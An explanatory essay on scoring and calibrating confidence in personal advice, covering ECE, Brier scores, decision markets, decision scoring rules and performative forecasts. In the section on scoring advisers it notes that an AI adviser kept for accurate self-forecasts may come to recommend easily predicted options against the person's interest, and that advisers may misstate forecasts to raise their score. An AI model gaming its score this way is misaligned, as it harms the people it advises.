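# Calibrated confidence in personal advice that has no ground truth

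## What calibration means and where personal advice departs from it

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities someone states and how often the stated things turn out true. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days is calibrated at that number if it rains on about 70 of them, and calibrated overall if the same holds for every number the forecaster uses. The idea comes from the study of forecasting, and researchers now use it to judge the confidence that AI systems attach to their answers. Rain forecasts are easy to test because rain either falls or it doesn't. People also ask friends, counsellors and now AI systems for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or end a relationship. The reply may come with some degree of confidence, in words or numbers, but it is much harder to say what would make that confidence correct.

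### Forecasts and frequencies

Suppose rain falls on 100 of 200 days, and three forecasters cover all of them.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 40% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Timid | 60% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Corrected | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Corrected | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Base-rate | 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a record like the timid forecaster's as their example of miscalibration. The usual measure of the fault is expected calibration error, or ECE. For each probability q that a forecaster used, let n be the number of days with that forecast and m the number of those days on which it rained. Perfect calibration requires m = qn for every q. ECE is the average size of the miss:

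ECE = (1/T) × Σ n · |q − m/n|

Here T is the total number of days, and the sum runs over every probability the forecaster used. The timid forecaster is off by 0.2 at both probabilities, so the ECE is (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.2) / 200 = 0.2. The other two forecasters have an ECE of 0.

But a person who hears "50%" from the base-rate forecaster every evening learns nothing about which days will be wet. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) compares this forecaster with one who has a crystal ball, says 0% or 100% each night, and is always right. Both are calibrated. Even the timid forecaster, who is miscalibrated, is more helpful than the base-rate one. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the stated chance reaches 50% makes the right choice on 160 of the 200 days by following the timid forecaster, and on only 100 by following the base-rate forecaster. Similarly, a careers adviser who says "60%"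 to every client because 60% of such moves work out would be calibrated, but would tell no client anything about their own case. Proper scoring rules do distinguish between these forecasters. They score each probability against what happened, and forecasters can expect the best score when they report what they actually believe.

ECE can also change sharply when the predictions barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two kinds of case, one that always ends in "no" and one that always ends in "yes". A predictor that says 50% for both has an ECE of 0. If it instead says 49.9% for the first kind and 50.1% for the second, its ECE rises to 0.499, although the predictions have, if anything, improved. The common fix is to sort predictions into bins, but the result can then depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even.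 An ECE figure on its own therefore deserves some suspicion in any field.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, using ten bins plus an extra one for answers given with complete certainty. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. One test asked the models to guess a person's age at death from only their sex and a minimum age, and to estimate the chance that the guess would fall within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models gave a 34.2% chance when the true chance was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they gave 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The true chances came from US life tables, but no similar table exists for a question like "Should I leave my job?"

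Measured calibration depends on the labels as much as on the formula. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions, checked every answer marked wrong, and found that the automatic marking had rejected several correct ones. After they fixed those labels and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for one model and from 0.88 to 0.919 for the other. A good part of the apparent overconfidence also disappeared, because a correct, confident answer marked wrong looks the same as an overconfident mistake. A few bad labels can distort the results this way even in trivia, where someone can look up the right answer. Meyer and colleagues define confidence as the probability of being factually correct, and they state that their setting excludes subjective advice.

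### "I am 70% sure you should take it"

A person with a secure job has an offer of a new one. They rate how fulfilling and how secure each job would be, out of 10.

| Option and result | Probability | Fulfilment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | certain | 4 | 7 |
| Take the new job, and it works out | 0.6 | 9 | 6 |
| Take the new job, and it fails | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |

The person puts weight w on fulfilment and 1−w on security, where w lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over its two possible results, the new job scores 7 for fulfilment (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4) and 4 for security (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1). Staying scores 4 for fulfilment and 7 for security, so the table doesn't show which option is better until someone supplies w.

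Suppose an adviser says, "I am 70% sure you should take it." This could mean at least four things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

An adviser's stated confidence could be a forecast of events, such as a 70% chance that a new job works out. A researcher can test this forecast by defining "works out", for example as still holding the job after two years, and counting how many people do. If an adviser told many such people 70% and the true figure was 60%, the adviser would be overconfident by ten percentage points.

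Confidence in personal advice could be a forecast of how the person will feel, such as a 70% chance that they will be glad a year later that they took the job. This differs from a forecast of events, since people can keep a job and resent it, or lose one within months and be happy they tried. A researcher can check the forecast by asking the person a year later, but by then they have lived with the choice and may judge it by different standards.

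The 70% can also be read as the probability that taking the job is the better option by the person's own values. If the adviser accepts every number in the table, the only unknown is w, so the 70% is the adviser's probability that the person cares more about fulfilment than about security. The adviser can check this by asking, if the person has a settled w and can report it. Even then, following up with that one person cannot show whether taking the job turned out better than staying would have.

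The adviser may instead mean that the balance of known reasons fairly clearly favours the new job, and that it would take a substantial new fact to reverse it. On this reading 70% is not the frequency of anything, and no later event could show that it was too high. One can still check whether the number responds sensibly to new information. It should drop if the adviser learns that the new employer is running out of money, and should not change in response to an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the office walls.

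People misunderstand percentages even in statements much simpler than personal advice, such as weather forecasts. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in five cities who were asked what that forecast meant. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, that rain follows on 30% of days like today. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens only a third to a fifth did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A few respondents thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. The paper also describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in every ten would have problems, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their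 own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to the missing reference class, the class of events that the percentage refers to. Meteorologists can prevent this confusion by naming the class, but an adviser who says "70% sure you should" may not have one in mind.

### Three obstacles

Even an adviser who picks one meaning and states it carefully runs into difficulties that a weather forecaster doesn't have.

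One is the missing counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had the person chosen the other option. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A person u has two potential results, Y<sub>t</sub>(u) under the new job and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) under the old one. The effect of the change on that person is Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), and nobody can observe both terms. Turning a light switch on and off effectively shows both results, if we assume the room stays the same in between. But a person can't undo a career change and return to the same starting point. The table above stipulates values of 4 and 7 for staying, but once the person has left, those are also guesses.

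Statisticians get around this problem by comparing groups. If chance decides who takes the new job and who stays, the difference between the group averages estimates the average effect, but not how many people the change helped. If 60% of those who move end up satisfied, against 50% of those who stay, moving might have helped 10% of people and harmed none, or helped 50% and harmed 40%. The data would be the same in both cases. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) concludes more generally that the probability that a treatment harms instead of helping cannot be determined without both potential outcomes for the same person. An adviser who claims to be 70% sure that the move is better for *you* is estimating nearly the same probability.

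Advice also depends on the values of the person asking, which a weather forecast can leave out. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9, so it makes sense to carry one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who minds carrying an umbrella more will use a higher threshold. The forecaster doesn't need to know these preferences, because each listener can combine the same calibrated probability with their own losses. An adviser who says "you should take the umbrella" has already combined the two, and rainfall records can't show whether that was right for a listener whose losses are unknown. Decisions are called preference-sensitive when the best option depends on the values of the person who must live with it. In the job example, even flawless forecasts could lead to advice that is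 wrong for half the people who receive it.

The last obstacle is that the person decides once, while calibration is a property of a series of cases, and someone has to choose which cases belong in the series. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the example of Emily, whom an algorithm scores 8 out of 10 for some risk. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women. Emily belongs to all of these groups, so the algorithm's calibration by race and by age doesn't settle what the 8 means for her. Someone weighing a job offer also belongs to many groups, such as people who change jobs, people in that trade, and people with two children and a mortgage. Narrowing the group doesn't solve the problem because, as Dawid points out, the group shrinks until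 only that person is left.

This obstacle is less serious than the other two, however. It affects the client, who gets one life, more than the adviser, who may see thousands of clients. Dawid's account of calibration doesn't require the events in a series to be of the same type. An adviser can forecast one client's redundancy, another's promotion and a third's divorce, and an examiner can still compare the whole set of probabilities with what happened. A good record gives a client some reason to trust the adviser on the next case, but it doesn't guarantee anything about that case, because changing any finite number of forecasts in an infinite series leaves its calibration intact. Nor can more forecasts show what would have happened if the client had chosen differently, or what the client values.

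### No right answer, or one that nobody can see

"There is no ground truth" can mean that an answer exists but nobody can observe it, or that there is no answer. Whether this person would have been more satisfied after staying is plausibly a question of the first kind. Whether fulfilment matters more than security may have no right answer for people in general. A person with firm priorities can answer it for themselves, but for someone who is torn, there may be no answer yet. The probability of an outcome in a single case may also be unknown or may not exist. Dawid refuses to have his forecasts judged as estimates of a person's "objective" risk, partly because nobody knows such risks and partly because, in his view, they don't exist.

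A calibration score doesn't show whether annotators disagree because some of them missed the right answer or because they value different things. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares the confidence of small models scoring educational assessments with the majority verdict of trained annotators. Claude Haiku's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.051 where the annotators were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Gemini Lite's rose from 0.066 to 0.374. Some of that increase may be bad calibration, but some may come from comparing a model that was rightly unsure with a label that one annotator in three rejected. More careful annotation will bring the label closer to the right answer if there is one and the annotators missed it. But if reasonable people differ over values, adding annotators will only measure the split more precisely, and a model that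 reports 65% confidence may be describing that split well.

Three notions of confidence address these difficulties in different ways. Outcome confidence is the adviser's probability that a particular event, such as the new job lasting two years, will follow a given choice. Proper scoring rules can test it on the option the person takes. Recommendation confidence, which comes from decision analysis, is the adviser's probability that the recommended option is better for this person by their own values. Reasons-based confidence measures how strongly the known considerations favour an option and how easily a new consideration would change that balance.

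## Theory: scoring an adviser when only the chosen option is observed

Checking outcome confidence against what happened works well when the forecast doesn't affect what the person does. But people ask for advice to guide their choices, and a score that rewards accuracy can then also reward bad recommendations.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces scoring rules to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be the stated probability. The Brier score is the penalty (q − y)². An adviser who believes that the true chance is p, and states q, expects a penalty of

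p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The adviser's answer doesn't affect the last term. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the adviser does best by stating p. This rule is strictly proper because honesty is the only best policy. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat fee of $5 for any forecast is also proper, since nobody gains by lying, but not strictly proper, and it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

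Some rules look just as sensible but fail to reward honest reporting. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, without the square, an adviser who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q. This falls as q rises, so the adviser would do best to report 100%.

Over many forecasts, the same algebra splits the average Brier penalty into three parts. Sort the forecasts by the probability stated. For each stated probability q<sub>k</sub>, let n<sub>k</sub> be the number of forecasts and f<sub>k</sub> the share of them that came true. Let T be the total number of forecasts and f the share of all events that happened. Within one group the average penalty is (q<sub>k</sub> − f<sub>k</sub>)² + f<sub>k</sub>(1 − f<sub>k</sub>). Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

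average penalty = (1/T) Σ n<sub>k</sub>(q<sub>k</sub> − f<sub>k</sub>)² − (1/T) Σ n<sub>k</sub>(f<sub>k</sub> − f)² + f(1 − f)

The terms are, in order, calibration error, resolution and inherent uncertainty. Resolution is how far the forecaster manages to separate cases that turn out differently, and it lowers the penalty. For the rain forecasters of the previous section, who faced 100 wet days in 200, the figures are:

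| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Inherent uncertainty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid (40% or 60%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Corrected (20% or 80%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Base-rate (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crystal ball (0% or 100%) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The timid forecaster beats the base-rate forecaster, as in the umbrella decision. Inherent uncertainty depends on the events, not the forecaster, so it doesn't distort comparisons when everyone forecasts the same 200 days. It can distort them when forecasters influence which events take place.

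Researchers now train language models on this score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gave a model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward. Both methods need an answer key, which personal advice lacks.

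### When the forecast decides what happens

Suppose a person asks for the chance of success under each option and then takes the option with the highest number. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that this procedure can give the adviser a reason to lie. In their example, which Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*, one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is another strictly proper rule. If the adviser is honest, the person takes the 50% option and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If the adviser claims that the better option has only a 20% chance and forecasts the other honestly at 25%, the person takes the worse option and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie goes undiscovered because the person never takes the better option. The Brier score creates the same incentive,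 since lying lowers the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.19.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't help much. Othman and Sandholm proved that, when the person always takes the option with the highest predicted success, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the adviser forecasts the chosen option honestly and that the person chooses the best option. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike and rewards only accuracy. A rule that gives a higher score when things go well can avoid this problem, but someone must first decide what counts as going well.

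The problem first came up for decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a prediction market that uses a scoring rule, each trader revises the current forecast and earns the improvement in its score. A decision market runs one such market per option, takes the option that looks best, and cancels the bets on the others. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports these beliefs, the company picks wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company picks solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 1/3 chance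 of profit instead of 2/5.

An adviser whose probabilities are all correct can still mislead through the choice of outcomes to forecast. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) describe a firm that compares its old software with an update and values the four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0. Under the full forecast, the old software has a slightly higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45. If the adviser merges "minor failure" and "major failure" into one outcome, and the firm treats the two as equally likely, the update looks better, at 7.8 against 7.1. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can in general induce a single adviser to offer the set of outcomes that matters for the decision. In the job example, "works out" and "fails" are merged outcomes too.

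### Leaving the choice to chance

Chen and colleagues found a repair. The person chooses at random, giving every option some chance of selection, and divides the adviser's score by the chance of the option that came up. Suppose the person takes the new job with probability r and stays with probability 1 − r. An honest adviser expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 on the new job (0.6 × 0.4) and 0 on staying, which is certain. After the division, the total is

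r × (0.24 / r) + (1 − r) × (0 / (1 − r)) = 0.24

The r cancels, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the person toward a particular option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant gives the marked question more weight the less likely it was to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any question.

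They also prove that every option in a market must have a non-zero chance of being chosen, and that the same holds for a single adviser, with rare exceptions. Otherwise, an adviser has no incentive to be accurate about an option that nobody will ever try. The chance can be tiny, but the smaller it is, the more the score must be scaled up. If a rejected option still has a 1% chance of being tried, its score is multiplied by 100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) lists two resulting drawbacks, highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for whoever pays them.

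For a marriage or a job, having to follow a random result is a bigger problem than the cost in money. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change policy. That reverses one decision in 72. If 7,200 people in good marriages asked whether to stay, and all were told that they should, about 100 of them would have to leave because of the dice. Someone who is torn may let a coin decide, but here people who are sure would sometimes have to follow the coin too. Bluffing would not work, because the adviser has to believe that the person would go through with it. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random.

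Some scoring methods don't require the person to choose at random. Hudson scores each of two advisers by their own accuracy minus the other's. An easily predicted option raises both accuracies equally, so neither adviser gains by promoting it, and the person can take the option that looks best. Hudson's main proof assumes that both advisers know the same true probabilities, and even then they have a strict incentive to be honest only about the option the person takes. Wang and Pfeiffer score forecasts against a signal available before the decision, such as the decision-maker's own private evidence or another adviser's report. This removes the incentive to steer the decision, but the forecast is now about the signal, so it is only as relevant to the person's life as the signal is.

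The easiest solution is for the adviser to give the probability after the person has made the choice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) locates the breakdown in cases where the person follows the advice and then sees only the chosen option's result. If the person has already accepted a job when the adviser gives a probability that it will last two years, the probability can't influence the choice, so the Brier score is proper again in that respect. The forecast comes too late to help the person decide whether to take the job, but it can still help them decide how much to save.

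### A share in the outcome

Most people who ask for advice want a recommendation rather than a table of probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer study this case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. An expert recommends an option and predicts its outcome. The person follows the recommendation, sees the result, and pays the expert by a rule fixed in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which rules make it best for the expert to be honest about both the recommendation and the prediction.

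Rewarding an adviser for accuracy fails badly. In the job example, suppose the person puts a weight of 0.7 on fulfilment and 0.3 on security. The new job is then worth 8.1 if it works out and 3.1 if it fails, or 6.1 on average, while staying is worth 4.9, so the person should take the new job. Suppose the adviser is rewarded by the reward form of the Brier score, which is twice the probability stated for what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. An honest adviser's expected score is the sum of the squared probabilities.

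| Recommendation | Average value to the person | Adviser's expected accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4.9 | 1² = 1 |
| Take the new job | 6.1 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |

The adviser recommends staying and says this is certain to leave the person with what they already have. It does, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated and an audit of the adviser's record would find no error. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the best option leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and a bad option leads to one bad outcome for certain. The expert expects a score of 1/m for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

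They prove that no rule fully avoids this. If a rule never gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse option, it can strictly reward the expert for accurately reporting only the recommended option's expected utility (its average value to the person). Any reward for getting other details right would tempt the expert towards options whose details are easy to predict.

The rules that work give or sell the adviser a share in the outcome. Suppose the adviser earns one point for every ten points of value that the person gets. Recommending the new job then earns 0.61 on average and recommending staying earns 0.49, so the adviser does best by recommending the option that is better for the person. A fixed share encourages an honest recommendation but doesn't reveal the adviser's estimate of the value. The person can get both by selling shares at a rising price. In the simplest version, m shares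 cost m²/2 in total, so the marginal price per share is m. An adviser who thinks that a share is worth 0.61 keeps buying until the price reaches 0.61, so the quantity bought reveals the estimate. Claiming 0.8 would mean paying more for the last shares than the adviser thinks they are worth. The rules must also bar advisers from betting against the person, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an option that is likely to fail.

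Damani and colleagues' reward for language models is a point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. If q is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward equals 2qy − q², exactly twice the payoff from buying q shares at the rising price. The point for correctness stops the model from avoiding the penalty by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. Using this reward for advice would require replacing "correct" with "good for the person".

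The theorem also limits what such an adviser will tell the person about risk. Suppose the new job could also turn out middling, an outcome this person would value at 5.6.

| Adviser's forecast for the new job | Works out (8.1) | Middling (5.6) | Fails (3.1) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 55% | 10% | 35% | 6.1 |
| Safe | 25% | 70% | 5% | 6.1 |

Under any proper rule of this kind, an adviser who believes the risky forecast loses nothing on average by reporting the safe one. This matters to a person with a mortgage, who would want to know whether the chance of failure is 35% or 5%. Few life decisions have just two possible outcomes, but for those that do, the problem disappears if the values of both are known. If the values are 8.1 and 3.1, an average of 6.1 means the better outcome has a 60% chance.

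Confidence in a recommendation is even harder to score. The adviser reveals that the new job is worth 6.1 and, by recommending it, implies that staying is worth less. The person doesn't learn whether staying is worth 4.9 or 6.0, so they can't tell whether the choice is clear or close. An adviser who says "I am 70% sure that this is better for you" is comparing two options, but the payment depends on only one of them.

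The theorem shows that no rule is perfect, but an imperfect one may do little harm. Suppose the adviser gets the same share of one point per ten, plus 0.05 times the accuracy score. Recommending staying now brings an extra 0.05 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.024 points. That changes the advice only for people whose weight on fulfilment lies between 0.50 and 0.54, and for them the new job is better by less than a quarter of a point out of ten. Everyone else gets the right recommendation and an honest forecast. But if the accuracy score counts in full, the adviser tells everyone to stay, including someone who cares only about fulfilment. The harm therefore depends on how large the reward for accuracy is relative to the adviser's stake in the person's welfare, and setting that ratio requires a measure of welfare.

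### What the share presupposes

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a firm that hires a consultant. The firm has a value in dollars and can pay the consultant in shares whose worth both sides know, but personal advice has no equivalent of that value or those shares.

Writing the payment rule requires knowing the person's utility function. If the rule puts a weight of 0.7 on fulfilment and the person's real weight is 0.3, even an honest, well-informed adviser will recommend the new job, which is worth 4.9 to this person, over staying, which is worth 6.1. Hudson regards the difficulty of specifying a utility function as the main drawback of this approach, and symmetric rules are attractive because they don't need one. A share rewards good advice only if someone has written down the person's values, whereas an accuracy score doesn't require knowing them but can reward bad advice.

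The result must also be observable in units of value. Anyone can check whether the person still has the job, but only the person can score how fulfilling it is, and they may give a high score out of politeness or to justify their choice. Hudson adds that a share can fail when the outcome changes the person's utility function or their ability to report honestly. An adviser paid by reported satisfaction would have reason to favour options that make people report being satisfied, regardless of the options' other effects on them.

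*Beyond Self-Resolution* shows that one can score a recommendation even if the person ignores it, provided that the relevant fact comes to light either way and the value of each option given that fact is known. Umbrella advice meets both conditions, because it rains or not regardless of who carries an umbrella. Job advice meets the first only in part. If the new employer goes bankrupt within a year, that will be public even if the person stayed in their old job, and an examiner can count it against an adviser who said "take it". But if the person stayed, nobody will learn how they would have got on with the new manager.

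The theory also assumes that the adviser cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops this assumption. In one example, a mayor is choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and in a banquet hall, and the local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can still get an honest forecast by compensating the forecaster for what they lose by being honest, but setting the exact amount requires knowing how much the forecaster wants the hall to get the booking. A recruiter's commission is easy to look up, but it would be much harder to work out how much a friend who advises someone against moving abroad would miss them.

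These incentives matter even if an adviser never calculates how to improve its score. Hudson lists selection pressure, including economic competition, as one way a predictor can come to influence outcomes in ways that improve its score. If a company tests many versions of an AI adviser and keeps the one whose forecasts about its own recommendations are most accurate, it will tend to keep a version that recommends staying put.

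### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can affect the outcome by influencing the choice, and also by changing how the person acts afterwards. Someone told that a new job has a 90% chance of working out may commit to it more fully than someone told 30%. Forecasts that affect what they predict are called performative. Hudson's remedy is to ask for a separate forecast under each option, which works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice. That condition fails when the forecast also changes the person's effort and commitment after they choose.

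Suppose the chance that the new job works out is 30% plus half the probability the adviser states. If the adviser says 60%, the chance is 60%. Any other stated probability would differ from the resulting chance, so 60% is the honest forecast. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a number a fixed point.

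| Adviser states | Actual chance after hearing it | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The adviser scores best by saying 100%, which is twenty percentage points too high. The exaggeration makes success more likely and therefore easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the penalty for overstating the chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, in which the only honest forecast does not score best. Under fairly mild conditions on how forecasts affect outcomes, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome some chance is almost never honest. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

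For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct scoring rules that bring the best report as close as desired to an honest one. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and gives a simple class of rules for yes-or-no events that doesn't. These results about mathematical models don't show how much telling someone "60%" affects their effort in a new job, and the effect may often be too small to matter.

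Economists worried about this long before computer scientists did. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that forecasts can influence events and still be calibrated, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can efficiently learn such forecasts from data, however abruptly people respond to them, if it may pick at random among several predictions. The forecasts can be made as close to calibrated as one likes.

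But calibration may be worth very little. In Perdomo's example, an event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, and the event happens about half the time. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any constant forecast could produce in this world. A forecaster who always says 100% has an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a client succeeding in a new job, about half of the calibrated adviser's clients fail, compared with one in a hundred for the slightly overconfident adviser. But an adviser who always says 0% also has an error of 0.01, and 99% of that adviser's clients fail, so accuracy can't be the reason to prefer the overconfident adviser.

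When a forecast can influence the outcome, it is calibrated if the stated probability matches how often the outcome occurs among people who have heard the forecast. An examiner who sees only the record can't tell whether the adviser foresaw the results or helped to cause them. More than one forecast may also be calibrated. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct once published. If a client's commitment to a new job responded to an adviser's forecast in the same way, all three forecasts would be calibrated, and the adviser's choice among them would determine the client's chance of success.

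## Theory: confidence defined by the user's own decision problem

A careers adviser can avoid estimating people's values by only forecasting how each option would turn out and leaving the person to weigh the results. But many people ask what they should do, and to answer that, the adviser has to estimate their values as well as forecast the outcomes.

### One forecast for people with different aims

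Take all the cases in which a calibrated forecaster says q. The event happens in a fraction q of them. Let u(a, yes) be the value to some listener of taking action a when the event happens, and u(a, no) the value when it doesn't. A listener who takes action a in all of these cases gets, on average,

q × u(a, yes) + (1 − q) × u(a, no)

The listener would have calculated the same sum in advance by taking the forecast at face value. This holds for every action and every set of values, so the action that looks best given the forecast also does best on the recorded outcomes. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if taking the forecasts at face value is the best way to use them in every possible decision, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

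This is why people with different thresholds for carrying an umbrella can all use the same forecast, and the job example works the same way. Let p be the chance that the new job works out and w the weight the person gives to fulfilment. With the ratings given earlier, the new job is worth 1 + 5p + 3w and staying is worth 7 − 3w, so the threshold for p depends on w.

| Weight on fulfilment (w) | Chance of working out at which the move breaks even |
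|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 36% |

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a definition in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. A forecaster has decision calibration for a group of decision-makers if the average loss they calculate from the forecasts equals the average loss they actually suffer. This must hold for every loss function in the group and every decision rule designed for one of those loss functions. As a result, nobody in the group would do better by using a rule designed for someone else's losses, and each of them knows their average loss in advance. This knowledge is useful when results come late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients.

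The definition applies to a specified group because calibrating for everybody can take too much data. The amount needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that the requirement becomes manageable if each decision-maker chooses from a limited number of actions. This suits personal advice because a new job can turn out in hundreds of ways, but the person only has to accept or decline it.

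Researchers often check only whether a model's top answer is right as often as its confidence implies. Zhao and colleagues prove that passing this test is equivalent to decision calibration for people whose only choice is between giving an answer and saying "I don't know". That guarantee doesn't extend to someone deciding whether to move to another city for work, which is a different kind of choice.

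Decision calibration has two limits that matter for advice. It describes averages over a population, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee for any individual. Their model also assumes that the listener's action affects the loss but not the outcome, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. But we can observe whether a new job works out only for people who take it. If the well-prepared take the job and the hesitant stay where they are, a forecast of 60% can be exactly right for the first group and much too high for the second, yet the record will look perfect because it includes only the first group.

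### What miscalibration costs

Suppose an adviser says that the new job has a 50% chance of working out, when the true chance is 60%. This error changes the choice only of clients whose threshold lies between those numbers, which are those with a weight on fulfilment between 0.50 and 0.58. They stay when they should move, and lose at most half a point out of ten.

Hu and Wu propose measuring calibration by this kind of harm. For a single decision, they measure how much more the person would gain if each stated probability were corrected to the observed frequency. Calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The timid forecaster says 40% when the truth is 20% and 60% when it is 80%, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2. These errors do no harm to a person who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50%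 or above. But someone who loses 0.3 by carrying it on a dry day and 0.7 by getting wet should carry it at 30% or above. When this person hears "40%", they take the umbrella and lose 0.24 on average, but they would have lost 0.14 on average by leaving it at home.

Hu and Wu prove that CDL is never more than twice the ECE and never less than its square. The timid forecaster's ECE is 0.2, so its CDL is between 0.04 and 0.4. The range is wide because ECE doesn't measure whether the errors fall near anyone's threshold.

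Tiny errors in forecasts can lead to bad decisions if people act on the forecasts as stated. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on days that all turn out dry and a 49.99% chance on days that all turn out wet. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make this forecaster perfectly calibrated. Yet a person who carries an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or above makes the wrong choice every day. Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to the forecasts so that decisions don't depend on such small differences.

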